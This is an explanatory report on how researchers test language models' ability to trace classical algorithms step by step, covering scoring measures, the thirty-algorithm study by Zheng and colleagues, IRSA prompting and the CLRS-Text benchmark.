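# Testing whether language models can trace classical algorithms step by step

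## What a trace is and how it is scored

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that turns an input into an output. Examples include the method schoolchildren learn for adding long numbers and those programmers learn for sorting lists, finding a word in a text or drawing the tightest outline around a set of points. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used algorithms to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They give a model a known algorithm and an input, ask it to write out each step without running any code, and compare what it writes with what a computer does when it runs the same algorithm on the same input.

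These tests are attractive because a program can produce the answer key. Bubble sort on four numbers, for example, has one correct sequence of steps, and a ten-line program can print it. A researcher can therefore check a model's written work line by line, at any length, on newly generated inputs. This isn't possible for a legal opinion, because nobody can list the exact sequence of thoughts that leads from a dispute to a sound opinion. Researchers disagree about what the results show about reasoning in general, partly because the models keep changing. Many of the best-known experiments used models released between 2023 and 2025, and each score describes the model tested, as it was at that date.

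### Algorithms, states and traces

The *state* of an algorithm is the values of all its variables at one moment of its run. A *trace* is the written sequence of states, or of the actions that lead from one state to the next, as the algorithm runs on one input.

Insertion sort gives a small example. It goes through a list from left to right and moves each number leftwards until it stands in order among the numbers before it. Markeeva and colleagues (2024), in *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark*, illustrate it with the list [5 2 4 3 1]:

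| Number inserted | List afterwards |
|---|---|
| 2 | [2 5 4 3 1] |
| 4 | [2 4 5 3 1] |
| 3 | [2 3 4 5 1] |
| 1 | [1 2 3 4 5] |

This is a *faithful trace*, meaning that every written step is the one the named algorithm would take, with none skipped or added. Selection sort, which repeatedly swaps the smallest remaining number to the front, would also finish at [1 2 3 4 5], but its first state would be [1 2 4 3 5]. A model that wrote that state under the heading "insertion sort" would be using the wrong method, even if its final list was correct.

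Researchers also have to decide how much of the state the model should write. The state of insertion sort includes the current position as well as the list, but the table above leaves the position out. Markeeva and colleagues print only the variable that eventually becomes the output, because a full record of a graph algorithm would be too long for a small model to take in at once. As a result, their trace of insertion sort on an already sorted list repeats the same line. In *L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025), which uses short Python programs, each step gives the number of the line just executed and, if a variable changed, its name and new value.

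Some tests ask for actions instead. Podstawski (2026), in *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models*, writes the relation between the two as

s(t+1) = T(G, s(t), a(t)),

where G is the input (here a graph, meaning points joined by lines), s(t) is the state after t steps, a(t) is the next action, and T is the fixed rule that produces the new state. Given the starting state and the actions, a checker can rebuild all the states.

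### Writing as working memory

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far, computes one token, adds that token to the text and starts again. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of the theory, put this loop into a formula. Let w be the input and F(w) the token that the network computes from it. Then

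F⁰(w) = w, and Fⁱ(w) = Fⁱ⁻¹(w) · F(Fⁱ⁻¹(w)),

where the dot joins the new token to the end of the text. Inside F sits a fixed number of layers of computation, and that number stays the same whether the list to sort has two entries or a hundred.

A model that must answer at once has to do most of the sort within those layers. A model that first writes [2 5 4 3 1] can use that text as working memory when it computes the next line, so it needs to make only one more insertion. A *chain of thought* is text that a model writes before its answer and can read back as it continues. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

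*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons to expect that writing out the steps will help a model. The model can spend more computation on harder problems by writing more. It can store an intermediate result and refer back to it. A written value also stays exact, whereas a value held inside the network as a pattern of activity can drift a little with each operation. Researchers benefit too, because they can look through the written steps for common errors.

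Theorists have since made the first of these points precise. Nearly all language models use a network design called the *transformer*. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that if the number of written steps may grow as a polynomial of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Sorting, string matching and shortest paths all belong to P. The theorem shows that some setting of the network's weights could solve each of these problems, but only experiments can show whether training has given a particular model such a setting.

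*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) gives direct evidence that models use the intermediate values they write in a chain of thought. Replacing these values with random ones influenced the final output, while removing the tokens that held no results did not lower performance.

A test that compares traces checks only the written state, but a model does not have to write down all of the state. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied how versions of Olmo-3, a seven-billion-parameter model, add numbers of up to six digits. Simple classifiers could recover the carry digits from the model's internal activity. But when Dalton swapped in the activity from a problem with the opposite carry, the model never once in 64 attempts gave the complete answer expected from the changed carry. The role of this carry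 information in producing the answer is therefore unclear, and the swap may have targeted the wrong place.

### Why the tests exclude code tools

In a trace test, the language model must both write the intermediate reasoning and turn it into an answer, without running code. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) calls these two roles the trace generator and the executor, and the executor can be either the model or an external program. Many chatbots can write a short program and run it in a code interpreter. For a textbook algorithm this would produce a perfect trace, but the score would then measure the interpreter.

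Markeeva and colleagues switched off tools and interpreters for this reason, and also because they worried that a model with an interpreter could reproduce a remembered program without following any of the algorithm's steps. Computer science students often implement the standard textbook algorithms, so the code is common in public repositories such as GitHub, and most leading models have very likely trained on it.

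Sun and colleagues grant that external tools excel at discrete rules, but argue that plenty of reasoning depends on applying simple rules reliably in text, where there may be no program to call. That seems right, but a bad score doesn't show that a model would fail with tools. A model that loses its place in a hand-written sort may still sort a million numbers correctly if the user turns on a Python interpreter.

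### From *Learning to Execute* to scratchpads

The first well-known experiment of this kind did not use traces. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a recurrent neural network to predict what short Python programs print. This older design reads text one character at a time and carries a memory of fixed size. The programs contained additions, restricted multiplications, if-statements and single loops. The network read each program once and then produced the digits of the result, with no room for intermediate work. Training succeeded only after the researchers mixed easy programs with hard ones in a deliberate order. On a side task, adding two nine-digit numbers, the network reached 99% accuracy. That figure somewhat overstates the network's ability, because the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits when it predicted each digit, so an early mistake could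 not spoil the rest. They noted that accuracy would almost certainly be lower if the network had to produce the whole number alone.

Seven years later, Nye and colleagues, mostly at Google, kept the task but taught language models of up to 137 billion parameters to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before the answer. For Python programs, the model wrote each executed line followed by the values of the local variables. On small synthetic programs, the scratchpad raised the share of correct results from 11% to 26.5% when the model saw only a few examples, and from 20% to 41.5% after further training. Programs written by people were harder. With 374 training programs, the scratchpad model solved 5% of the tasks, while one that answered directly solved 10%. The scratchpad model did better only when the researchers added many more traces. Their best model then wrote an exactly correct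 trace about 42% of the time, on a subset of programs whose traces fitted into 512 tokens. In 2025, Sun and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, got 95% of traces entirely right on simplified synthetic programs that took 126 steps on average.

### Scoring a flawed trace

Bubble sort walks along a list, compares each pair of neighbours, swaps them if the larger one stands first, and repeats the walk until the list is in order. The list [64 34 25 12] begins exactly backwards, so every pair of numbers has to change places once. That makes six swaps and six states. Suppose a model leaves out the fourth:

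| Swap | True state | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [34 64 25 12] | [34 64 25 12] |
| 2 | [34 25 64 12] | [34 25 64 12] |
| 3 | [34 25 12 64] | [34 25 12 64] |
| 4 | [25 34 12 64] | (nothing) |
| 5 | [25 12 34 64] | [25 12 34 64] |
| 6 | [12 25 34 64] | [12 25 34 64] |

*Final-answer accuracy* is the share of inputs on which the last result is right, whatever the steps. This trace counts as a success because it ends in the sorted list. *Whole-trace accuracy* is the share of inputs on which every step is right, so the gap makes this trace a failure. Three correct lines come before the gap, so the number of *steps to first error* is 3.

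*Process accuracy* gives partial credit. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, a study of thirty textbook algorithms, define it as

process accuracy = (1/N) Σ (length of correct opening part) / max(length of written trace, length of true trace),

where the sum runs over N inputs. The model wrote five lines, the true trace has six, and the correct opening part has three, so this input contributes 3/6, or one half. Dividing by the longer of the two traces closes a loophole. Without that rule a model could write three correct lines, stop, and score 3/3.

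This formula gives no credit for anything after the first mistake. Sun and colleagues count steps the same way, arguing that a model may enter the wrong branch of a program after an error, which makes everything later wrong as well. The rule is too harsh for the bubble-sort trace, since the last two lines are true states of the algorithm. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a more forgiving measure, *step accuracy*, which counts a step as correct if it follows properly from the state the model had just written, even if that state was wrong. The model's fourth line fails this check because it jumps over two swaps at once, but the fifth line passes, so the step accuracy is 4/5.

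Podstawski uses "step accuracy" differently, to mean how often the model chooses the right next action when it is given a correct state every time. A one-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on Borůvka's algorithm, which connects all the points of a network using links with the lowest total weight. It chose the right action 92.7% of the time from correct states. When each choice fed into the next state, it reached the right final answer on only 21.3% of the graphs. Part of the drop occurs because a run has about 24 steps and a single mistake can ruin it.

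Other papers use different names for the same scores. *ProcBench* (Fujisawa, Nobe and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 23 kinds of simple string and number manipulation, with full instructions, and independently defined four of the measures.

| Measure | Bubble-sort trace | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer accuracy | right | Final Match (Fujisawa and colleagues) |
| Whole-trace accuracy | wrong | Intermediate Accuracy (Zheng and colleagues); Sequential Match (Fujisawa and colleagues) |
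| Steps to first error | 3 | Prefix Match Length (Fujisawa and colleagues) |
| Process accuracy | 3/6 | Prefix Accuracy (Fujisawa and colleagues) |
| Step accuracy | 4/5 | |

The same outputs can score differently depending on the measure. On the longest *ProcBench* problems, which have 17 to 25 steps, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 0.60 on process accuracy but 0.33 on whole-trace accuracy.

Several prominent experiments use scoring that would mark the flawed bubble sort as correct. In their main results, Zheng and colleagues compare only the value in the last line with the correct one. Markeeva and colleagues extract the final list and ignore the trace before it. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) also scores the first final answer the model gives, but it separately counts the written steps, which would show that the trace has five steps instead of six. The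 whole-trace measures used by Sun and colleagues, Fujisawa and colleagues, and Nye and colleagues would all mark the sort as wrong.

Zheng and colleagues scored only the last line because models describe their steps in loose and varying language, which makes the intermediate values hard to extract automatically. The output for one problem could also run to a hundred lines, and there were 260 problems per model. They also argue that the more complex an algorithm is, the harder it is to guess its result without doing the steps, so correct answers on every input strongly suggest correct steps. This is a good argument that a model isn't guessing, but a weaker one that it isn't skipping steps or using an easier method without saying so, since anyone can see the sorted order of four numbers at a glance.

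The evidence is mixed on whether final-answer accuracy reflects the correctness of the steps. Fujisawa and colleagues found that, averaged over their tasks, final-answer accuracy behaved almost identically to the measures that check the steps. They used seven models from 2024 and tasks whose steps offer few shortcuts. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), however, describes models that often answer correctly after traces that never pass a checker.

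Checking every step can also make scores depend on formatting and naming. Fujisawa and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to convert each response into a standard format before scoring, and they warn that the scores partly reflect that conversion. Nye and colleagues found that in their few-example test on synthetic programs, the model kept calling the final value "v0", as the program did, when the expected name was "output". Its accuracy was roughly zero under the original rule and 26.5% once they accepted "v0".

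*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) uses a different method to assess what happens after the first error, scoring written states under two definitions of correctness. If "cumulative" accuracy is higher than "anchored" accuracy, the model tends to recover from earlier mistakes in later states. Most trace tests have no such measure, so they can't distinguish a model that recovers from an error from one that doesn't.

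### Length, planning and execution

*Horizon length* is the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls below a set level, usually one half. If 52 of 100 runs are free of errors after 40 steps and 49 after 41, the horizon is 41. *Length generalization* is performance on inputs longer than those seen in training. Nye and colleagues tested it by training models to add numbers of up to eight digits, then giving them nine- and ten-digit numbers. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while those with one improved steadily as model size increased.

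Sinha and colleagues also separate *planning*, deciding which steps to take, from *execution*, carrying them out. A puzzle with no instructions tests both. A prompt that spells out the algorithm removes most of the planning, so a failure there is better evidence of trouble with execution. It is still not conclusive, because the model may have misread the instructions or abandoned them.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

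When Zheng and colleagues write that a model "faithfully executes the loop", they are comparing its text with the procedure in the prompt. Panda and colleagues use the word in the same way. Separate research on *chain-of-thought faithfulness* studies whether the text reflects the computation that produced the model's answer. This means comparing the text with the model's internal computation, so an algorithm's reference run doesn't help.

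The steps a model describes can differ from the computation it performed. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. They found several paths working in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit, which combined to give 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model correctly described the school method of carrying the 1, but that was not how it had computed 95.

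The reverse can happen too. If a model makes a mistake in the second line of a bubble sort, continues from the wrong list and gives a wrong answer, its trace is unfaithful to bubble sort but may still accurately record how the model reached that answer.

Researchers therefore need other methods to study chain-of-thought faithfulness. In one, which Dalton summarizes, they plant a hint in a question and check whether the model changes its answer without mentioning the hint. Trace tests only check whether the written steps match the algorithm's. This report uses "faithful" in that sense until it discusses the evidence about chain-of-thought faithfulness.

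## Thirty textbook algorithms described in plain English

Zheng and colleagues obtained one of the most favourable early results on such tests. They described 26 textbook algorithms step by step in plain English, and GPT-4 gave the right answer on all 260 inputs. GPT-4 gave no right answers on four more algorithms, which they chose for their heavy arithmetic.

They tested three OpenAI models: the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and two older GPT-3.5 models, Text-Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They ran each input once at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model always choose the token it rates most probable. This setting matters for long traces. Zheng and colleagues point out that a model doesn't have to be certain of the right token, because at temperature zero any token with more than half the probability will be chosen. The model has to choose the right token at every point where a wrong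 one would spoil the run, and some runs are more than 200 lines long.

The algorithms come from *Introduction to Algorithms*, a standard university textbook and the basis of the CLRS benchmarks. The main set of 26 covers sorting, searching, string matching, scheduling, graphs and dynamic programming, which builds an answer from a table of answers to smaller problems. None needs harder arithmetic than adding decimals or multiplying whole numbers. The other four form the numeric set. They are least-squares regression, which fits a straight line to data, the discrete Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, and two methods for finding a convex hull, the Graham scan and the Jarvis march. Each of the 30 algorithms has ten random inputs.

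Zheng and colleagues kept the inputs small to save time and money and to stay within the models' limits on text length. Algorithms that make a single pass over a list mostly get nine or ten numbers. The sorts, the string matchers and most of the graph algorithms get four or five items, and two of the graph algorithms get only three or four. The traces can still be long. GPT-4 wrote 221 numbered lines to run the Floyd–Warshall algorithm on a network of four points. This algorithm finds the shortest route between every pair of points in a network.

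### How the prompts work

Each prompt sets out the input, lists numbered steps, and uses "go to" to send the model from one step to another. The prompt for binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, has three steps. In Step 1 the model computes the middle position. In Step 2 it compares the number there with the target and moves one end of the range. In Step 3 it goes back to Step 1 if any of the range is left. Because every jump is explicit, the model doesn't have to work out where a loop begins or ends.

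Several other rules reduce how much the model has to work out without writing it down. Zheng and colleagues write a list as A[0] = 4, A[1] = 5 and so on, because finding the sixth entry of an unlabelled list takes some counting. They replace fixed quantities with their values, so "i < n" becomes "i < 4". They also have the model write out the values it is comparing before it gives the result. In a program that checks whether brackets match, an answer of "yes, they match" would otherwise come before the two brackets appeared side by side in the text. For some comparisons, they have the model subtract one number from the other, write down the difference, and check its sign.

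The model numbers its lines, and the prompt includes the first line of the run, so that the model keeps executing the algorithm instead of paraphrasing the instructions. As output grows long and repetitive, models tend to write "..." or "repeat the above steps". Zheng and colleagues therefore prohibited "...", "Repeat" and "Continue". In one prompt, they call such phrases "lazy shortcuts" and warn that too little computation leads to a wrong answer. Most of the prompts they print contain only a general instruction not to jump steps.

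The researchers wrote some of the prompts by hand, and they recommend having GPT-4 draft others in the same style and then correcting the drafts. One prompt suddenly uses capitals in a question about whether a value is "NON-ZERO OR NOT", which looks like a fix added after a failed run. The paper doesn't mention using separate inputs to develop the prompts. GPT-4's perfect score may therefore be partly due to the researchers adjusting the wording until GPT-4 could follow it.

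### The scores

| Algorithm and task | GPT-3.5-Turbo, English | Text-Davinci-003, English | GPT-4, English | GPT-4, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 50% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Heapsort (another sort) | 90% | 20% | 100% | 50% |
| Binary search | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt (find a pattern in a text) | 30% | 10% | 100% | 80% |
| Maximum subarray (find the stretch of a list with the largest sum) | 40% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
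| Topological sorting (order the points of a graph along its links) | 10% | 10% | 100% | 20% |
| Bellman–Ford (shortest routes from one point) | 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Floyd–Warshall (shortest routes between all points) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Average of all 26, as published | 35.0% | 36.2% | 100% | 65.4% |

The published averages are 35.0%, 36.2% and 65.4%, but the paper's own rows average 33.8%, 35.0% and 64.6%. The differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

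The GPT-3.5 models failed most often on graphs, partly because graph algorithms take many lines and these models could handle only about 4,000 tokens of prompt and output together, half of GPT-4's limit. Some of their zeros therefore came from running out of room and are little evidence of whether the models could follow the steps. On the numeric set, all three models scored 0% on all four algorithms, even though Zheng and colleagues accepted numbers within 0.1 of the right value.

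### English steps against Python code

In a second condition, Zheng and colleagues kept the inputs but replaced the English steps with a Python program for the same algorithm. GPT-4's average accuracy fell from 100% to 65.4%. It still scored 100% on seven algorithms, including three of the four sorts, but only 20% on topological sorting and 0% on Floyd–Warshall.

They attribute the drop to GPT-4 having to work out which line of Python comes next, which an interpreter normally does. The transcripts for topological sorting, where both prompts use the same graph of four points, support this explanation. With English steps, GPT-4 moved from point 0 to point 3, went back to the step that scans a point's links, found that point 3 leads to point 2, and eventually printed the right answer. With the Python program, it reached point 3 and, on the next line, marked points 3 and 0 as finished without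 ever scanning point 3's links. The program uses an indented "while True" to return to the scan, whereas the English version uses an explicit "go to Step 2".

Other failures with code have different causes. In a scheduling problem, GPT-4 wrote that a list of five entries had no entry 4, but Python counts from 0, so entry 4 is the last one. In another run, it had to take the smaller of 1.50 and 0.75 + 0.06 + 0.77. The sum is 1.58, so the answer is 1.50, but GPT-4 wrote 1.58. It had done the addition and the comparison on one line, whereas with the English prompt for that algorithm, the model writes the sum before comparing.

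The English and Python prompts therefore differ in detail as much as in language. The English prompts contain reminders to print values, which the Python prompts mostly lack, and nobody tested a Python program with the same reminders added as print statements. English wasn't always better. GPT-3.5-Turbo did better with code on five algorithms, including bubble sort, where it scored 100% with code and 60% with English.

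Some of the low scores with code may not be due to execution errors. Text-Davinci-003 scored 0% on bubble sort from Python, yet on 60% of the inputs every intermediate list was correct, which means it reached the sorted list. Those answers probably failed because only the last line is scored and the model put something else there.

Zheng and colleagues also use the comparison to argue against memorization. Their English versions weren't on the internet, so a model that relied on memorized code should do better with Python. This is a fair argument against memorized runs, and the random inputs also make memorized answers unlikely. But familiarity with the algorithms may still have helped GPT-4 follow the English, and only programs new to the model could test that.

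### Worked examples instead of instructions

Many of these ideas about prompts came from an earlier experiment. In *GPT is becoming a Turing machine*, Jojic, Wang and Jojic (2023) gave a language model a complete worked run of an algorithm on one input, followed by a new input, and let it continue the pattern. They called the method IRSA, for "iteration by regimenting self-attention". A transformer uses self-attention to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one, and a rigid, repetitive example is meant to steer it towards the right earlier tokens. Their main experiments used Code-Davinci-002, a relative of GPT-3 with extra training on code.

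For bubble sort, their worked example sorts the list 2, 3, 1, 5. The tests use 100 lists of five digits, which need more comparisons per pass and between two and five passes, so the model can't simply copy the example's structure. It has to report both the sorted list and the number of swaps, but the score depends only on the number of swaps. This was a good choice because that number is much harder to see at a glance than the sorted order.

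With ordinary prompts the model got the number of swaps right about a quarter of the time, no better than always guessing the most common answer. One IRSA prompt raised this to 74% and another to 100%. The worked example in the better prompt has a fuller state, which includes the current position in the list and the number of pairs to compare, as well as the list itself, the swaps so far and whether the current pass has made a swap. The two prompts also differ in wording, so the extra variables may not explain the whole gap.

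Jojic and colleagues then tried prompts with no complete example. Each prompt begins one run, breaks off mid-sentence, and adds single steps from unrelated lists. The model joined these fragments into a working procedure and averaged between 97% and 99%, depending on the number of fragments. For these tests, the researchers also deleted text as the run went on, keeping only the prompt and the latest state. An algorithm's next step depends only on its current state, so earlier text is unnecessary if that state is complete. Deletion also saves tokens. An algorithm for finding the longest common subsequence of two strings (the longest series of letters that appears in both in the same order) fills in a whole table, and without deletion the model ran out of tokens on all but the shortest problems. With deletion, it scored 93% on strings of up to six letters and 28% on longer strings, where even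 one table often didn't fit.

Zheng and colleagues set out to show that a model needs neither worked examples nor deletion. They reused two of the earlier tasks:

| Method and model | Matching brackets | Longest common subsequence, short strings |
|---|---|---|
| IRSA, Code-Davinci-002 | 96% | 93% |
| English steps, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% | 38% |
| English steps, Text-Davinci-003 | 100% | 71% |
| English steps, GPT-4 | 100% | 100% |

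Their case is strong for GPT-4. It scored only 69% on the subsequence task with a plainer prompt in the test by Jojic and colleagues, so better instructions were enough to bring it to 100%. The results for older models are mixed. English steps with Text-Davinci-003 beat IRSA on brackets but clearly lost on subsequences, where the model has to keep track of a growing table. The two methods used different models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model.

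### A prefix table for string matching

Zheng and colleagues checked intermediate results for five algorithms to find out where the models went wrong. Their findings depend heavily on which variable they chose to check, and the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm (KMP) is an example.

KMP finds a short pattern inside a longer text. A naive search lines the pattern up with the text, compares letter by letter and, after a mismatch, moves the pattern along by one place and starts again. KMP avoids repeating comparisons by first studying the pattern. For each position, it records the length of the longest opening part of the pattern that also ends at that position, not counting the whole stretch itself. For the pattern AAB, the table is:

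| Part of the pattern | Longest opening part that is also an ending | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 |
| AA | A | 1 |
| AAB | none | 0 |

Suppose the pattern is AAB and the text is AAAB. The first two letters match, but the third letter of the text is A where the pattern has B. A naive search would restart the pattern from the second letter of the text. KMP instead looks up the entry for the part already matched, AA, and finds 1. This means the pattern's first letter is already matched, so KMP next compares the third letter of the text with the pattern's second letter. Both are A, and the next letters are both B, so the pattern starts at position 1 in the text, counting from 0.

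A trace of KMP thus has two halves, building the table and searching the text. Zheng and colleagues checked only the table. The results with English steps were:

| Algorithm | Model | Right answer | All checked values right | Process accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 60% | 60% | 71.7% |
| | Text-Davinci-003 | 70% | 70% | 81.4% |
| KMP | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 30% | 80% | 86.7% |
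| | Text-Davinci-003 | 10% | 50% | 66.7% |
| Task scheduling | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 40% | 40% | 71.0% |
| | Text-Davinci-003 | 50% | 50% | 50.0% |
| Optimal binary search tree | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 0% | 43.2% |
| | Text-Davinci-003 | 10% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Breadth-first search | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 10% | 0% | 18.7% |
| | Text-Davinci-003 | 0% | 0% | 0.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo built a perfect prefix table on eight of the ten KMP inputs but gave the right answer on only three, so on at least five inputs it went wrong after finishing the table. GPT-4 did the same on two inputs when it worked from Python code. For KMP, the paper's Intermediate Accuracy is therefore a weaker measure than whole-trace accuracy, because it covers only the prefix table, one variable in the first half of the run.

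GPT-4 scored 100% on all three measures for all five algorithms when the steps were given in English. This is the paper's best evidence that the model really followed the instructions.

### Left turns and right turns

Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 still followed the instructions on the numeric algorithms, where the arithmetic is harder, and that its errors there came mainly from miscalculation. The transcripts they print only partly support this.

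A convex hull is the tightest outline around a set of points, like a rubber band around nails in a board. The Jarvis march finds it by starting at the lowest point, choosing the next corner so that all the other points lie on one side of the line, moving there, and repeating until it returns to the start. To tell the sides apart, it uses a number called the cross product. For a path from point i to point j and on to point k, this is

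c = (xj − xi)(yk − yi) − (yj − yi)(xk − xi).

The path turns left at j if c is positive and right if c is negative. If c is zero, the points lie on one line. For example, when i = (0, 0) and j = (2, 0), the point k = (1, 1) gives c = 2 × 1 − 0 × 1 = 2, so the path turns left. The point k = (1, −1) gives c = −2, so the path turns right.

In the printed run there are nine points, numbered 0 to 8. GPT-4 correctly started at point 3, took point 0 as the first candidate for the next corner, and tested the others against it. For point 1 the calculation should be

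c = 8.33 × 3.84 − 0.07 × (−3.96) = 31.9872 + 0.2772 = 32.2644.

GPT-4 wrote 31.9868 − 0.2772 = 31.7096. It got the first product slightly wrong and subtracted where it should have added. But the algorithm uses only the sign of c, which is positive in both GPT-4's calculation and the correct one, so GPT-4 correctly kept point 0. It computed c for seven points in this round and got the first product slightly wrong each time, but always took the right branch.

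Since only the sign matters, errors in the last few digits can't explain why GPT-4 failed on every hull. In the next round, it made a worse mistake by skipping steps, which the instructions forbade. Starting from point 0, it went through three points and then, without computing the values for points 3 to 8, wrote that they would all be positive. The value for point 4 is −7.29 × 3.38 − 9.51 × 1.94, or about −43.1, so point 4 should have become the new candidate and eventually the next corner. GPT-4 moved to point 2 instead, which cut off a large part of the outline, and finished with three corners where the true hull has eight.

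The Graham scan sorts the points by their angle as seen from the lowest point, then goes through them in that order and removes any point where the path makes a wrong turn. To get the angles, GPT-4 had to produce arctangents with no intermediate steps. Seven of its eight angles were within 0.15 radians of the true value. The eighth was 3.054 instead of about 1.61. This arithmetic error moved that point from second place in the order to last, which was enough to make the answer wrong.

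GPT-4 then stopped following the instructions. At each of six turns it wrote "True" or "False" without computing c, and in five of them it did the opposite of what the prompt required, keeping a point after "True" or removing one after "False". The prompt's wording may be the cause. The prompt defines a function called "counter_clockwise" that returns "True" when c is zero or negative, although a negative c normally means a clockwise turn. GPT-4's choices mostly fit the textbook Graham scan, which removes a point when the turn is not counter-clockwise, so it may have been following a memorized version instead.

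The regression transcript fits the diagnosis of miscalculation better. GPT-4 gave the sum of nine products as 104,965 instead of 103,160, continued with that figure, and ended with a slope of 31.03 instead of 3.02. But the instructions had also asked it to add the products one at a time, and it put all nine on a single line. In the Fourier transform, its first mistake was in selecting entries from a list, which involves no arithmetic. It had to take every second entry of [1, 4, 9, 4], starting from the second, and wrote [4] instead of [4, 4].

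The 0% score is for GPT-3.5 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4, with these prompts and without a chance to write a long chain of thought first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced near-perfect traces in the 2025 test by Sun and colleagues, which is a good reason not to assume that later models would also score 0%, although that test didn't include convex hulls.

### How much 260 right answers can show

Ten inputs per algorithm is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of p on an algorithm gets all ten right with probability p¹⁰, which is 0.028 for p = 0.7. A perfect score is therefore just about compatible with a true rate near 70%. A score of zero is just as imprecise, since a model with a true rate of 30% would fail all ten about 3% of the time.

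The results for all 26 algorithms together give much firmer evidence. If GPT-4's true average accuracy were 98%, it would get 260 out of 260 only about once in 200 attempts, so its average on inputs of this kind was almost certainly higher. GPT-4 could still have a true accuracy of only 75% on one algorithm, since 100% on the other 25 would bring the average to 99%. The bracket task was tested most thoroughly, with a public test set of 1,000 strings, and GPT-4 got them all right.

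These calculations concern answers, and for 21 of the 26 algorithms Zheng and colleagues didn't check the steps. They argued that a model was unlikely to get every answer right with wrong steps. Their table contains two small exceptions. Text-Davinci-003 answered one search-tree problem correctly, and GPT-3.5-Turbo answered one breadth-first search problem correctly, although neither model got all the intermediate values right on any input for the same algorithm.

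GPT-4's printed transcripts contain more serious mistakes. Depth-first search follows links as far as possible, then backs up to try the ones it left. GPT-4 should have returned from point 1 to point 0 to check for more links, but it misread a value it had written earlier, treated point 1 as the start of the search, and never went back. The answer was still right because GPT-4 had already found every point reachable from point 0. It would have been wrong if point 0 had had another unvisited neighbour. In the topological sort with English steps, GPT-4 marked a point as finished while it was still exploring from it. This did not affect the result because the later steps on that graph only check whether the point is unvisited.

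The Floyd–Warshall transcript departs furthest from the correct steps. For every pair of points, the algorithm checks whether a detour through a third point would be shorter. With four points, there are 24 such checks. To avoid pointless ones, the prompt has the model subtract one point's number from another's and skip the check if the result is zero. GPT-4 also skipped it whenever this particular difference was negative, so it did only 12 of the 24 checks and none in the last of the four rounds. But no detour in this network is shorter than the direct link, so the right answer is identical to the table of distances in the prompt, and a model could have scored full marks by copying it. Text-Davinci-003 scored 100% on Floyd–Warshall and 0% on two other shortest-route algorithms. Checking its steps might have explained this odd result.

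Correct answers therefore do not establish that every step was correct. All 260 of GPT-4's answers were right, so mistakes that change the result must have been rare. But this scoring does not detect mistakes that leave the result unchanged, however often they occur, and many such mistakes are possible on small inputs. One remedy is to ask for an output that depends on more of the steps, as Jojic and colleagues did when they scored the number of swaps instead of the sorted list.

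## The CLRS-Text benchmark and the comparison with running code

Zheng and colleagues wrote their own prompts and chose their own inputs, so their scores are hard to compare with anyone else's. Researchers who build neural networks specially for algorithms had already solved this problem with a shared benchmark called CLRS. It is named after Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote *Introduction to Algorithms*. CLRS-Text, a 2024 version for language models, has the same thirty tasks in text form.

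### Thirty algorithms for graph networks

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković et al., 2022) started with 94 algorithms and data structures from the book and kept thirty. It leaves out NP-hard problems because no known method solves them both exactly and quickly on every large input, so a program could not reliably produce the answer key. It also leaves out tasks whose answer is a computed number, since the score would depend on how a network represents numbers. It keeps shortest-route algorithms, but the network has to name the links on each route instead of giving its length. Merge sort is left out because it needs extra memory during the run.

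The benchmark was designed for graph neural networks. Such a network keeps a list of numbers for every point of a graph and updates all the lists in rounds. In a typical design, every point receives messages from the others, keeps the largest value in each position, and combines the result with its own numbers. The network learns one rule for sending and combining messages and applies it at every point, so a network trained on 16 points can run unchanged on 64. Many classical algorithms work in a similar way. A shortest-route search, for example, compares the routes to each point through its neighbours and keeps the best one. Lists and strings can also be represented as graphs, with each number or letter as a point.

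The benchmark also supplies the intermediate states of each run, which Veličković and colleagues call "hints". During training, a network must predict the next hint in every round as well as the answer at the end. Without hints, the training data would not show which sorting algorithm to follow, because insertion sort, bubble sort, heapsort and quicksort all give the same answer for the same list.

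Veličković and colleagues shortened the hints to suit graph networks. Textbook insertion sort moves a number left one place at a time, but a graph network can compare the number with all the earlier ones at once, so the hints show the list only when the number has reached its place. This is why the trace of [5 2 4 3 1] at the start of this report has one line for each number inserted. A model that wrote out every move would follow the textbook more closely, but its trace would not match the benchmark's.

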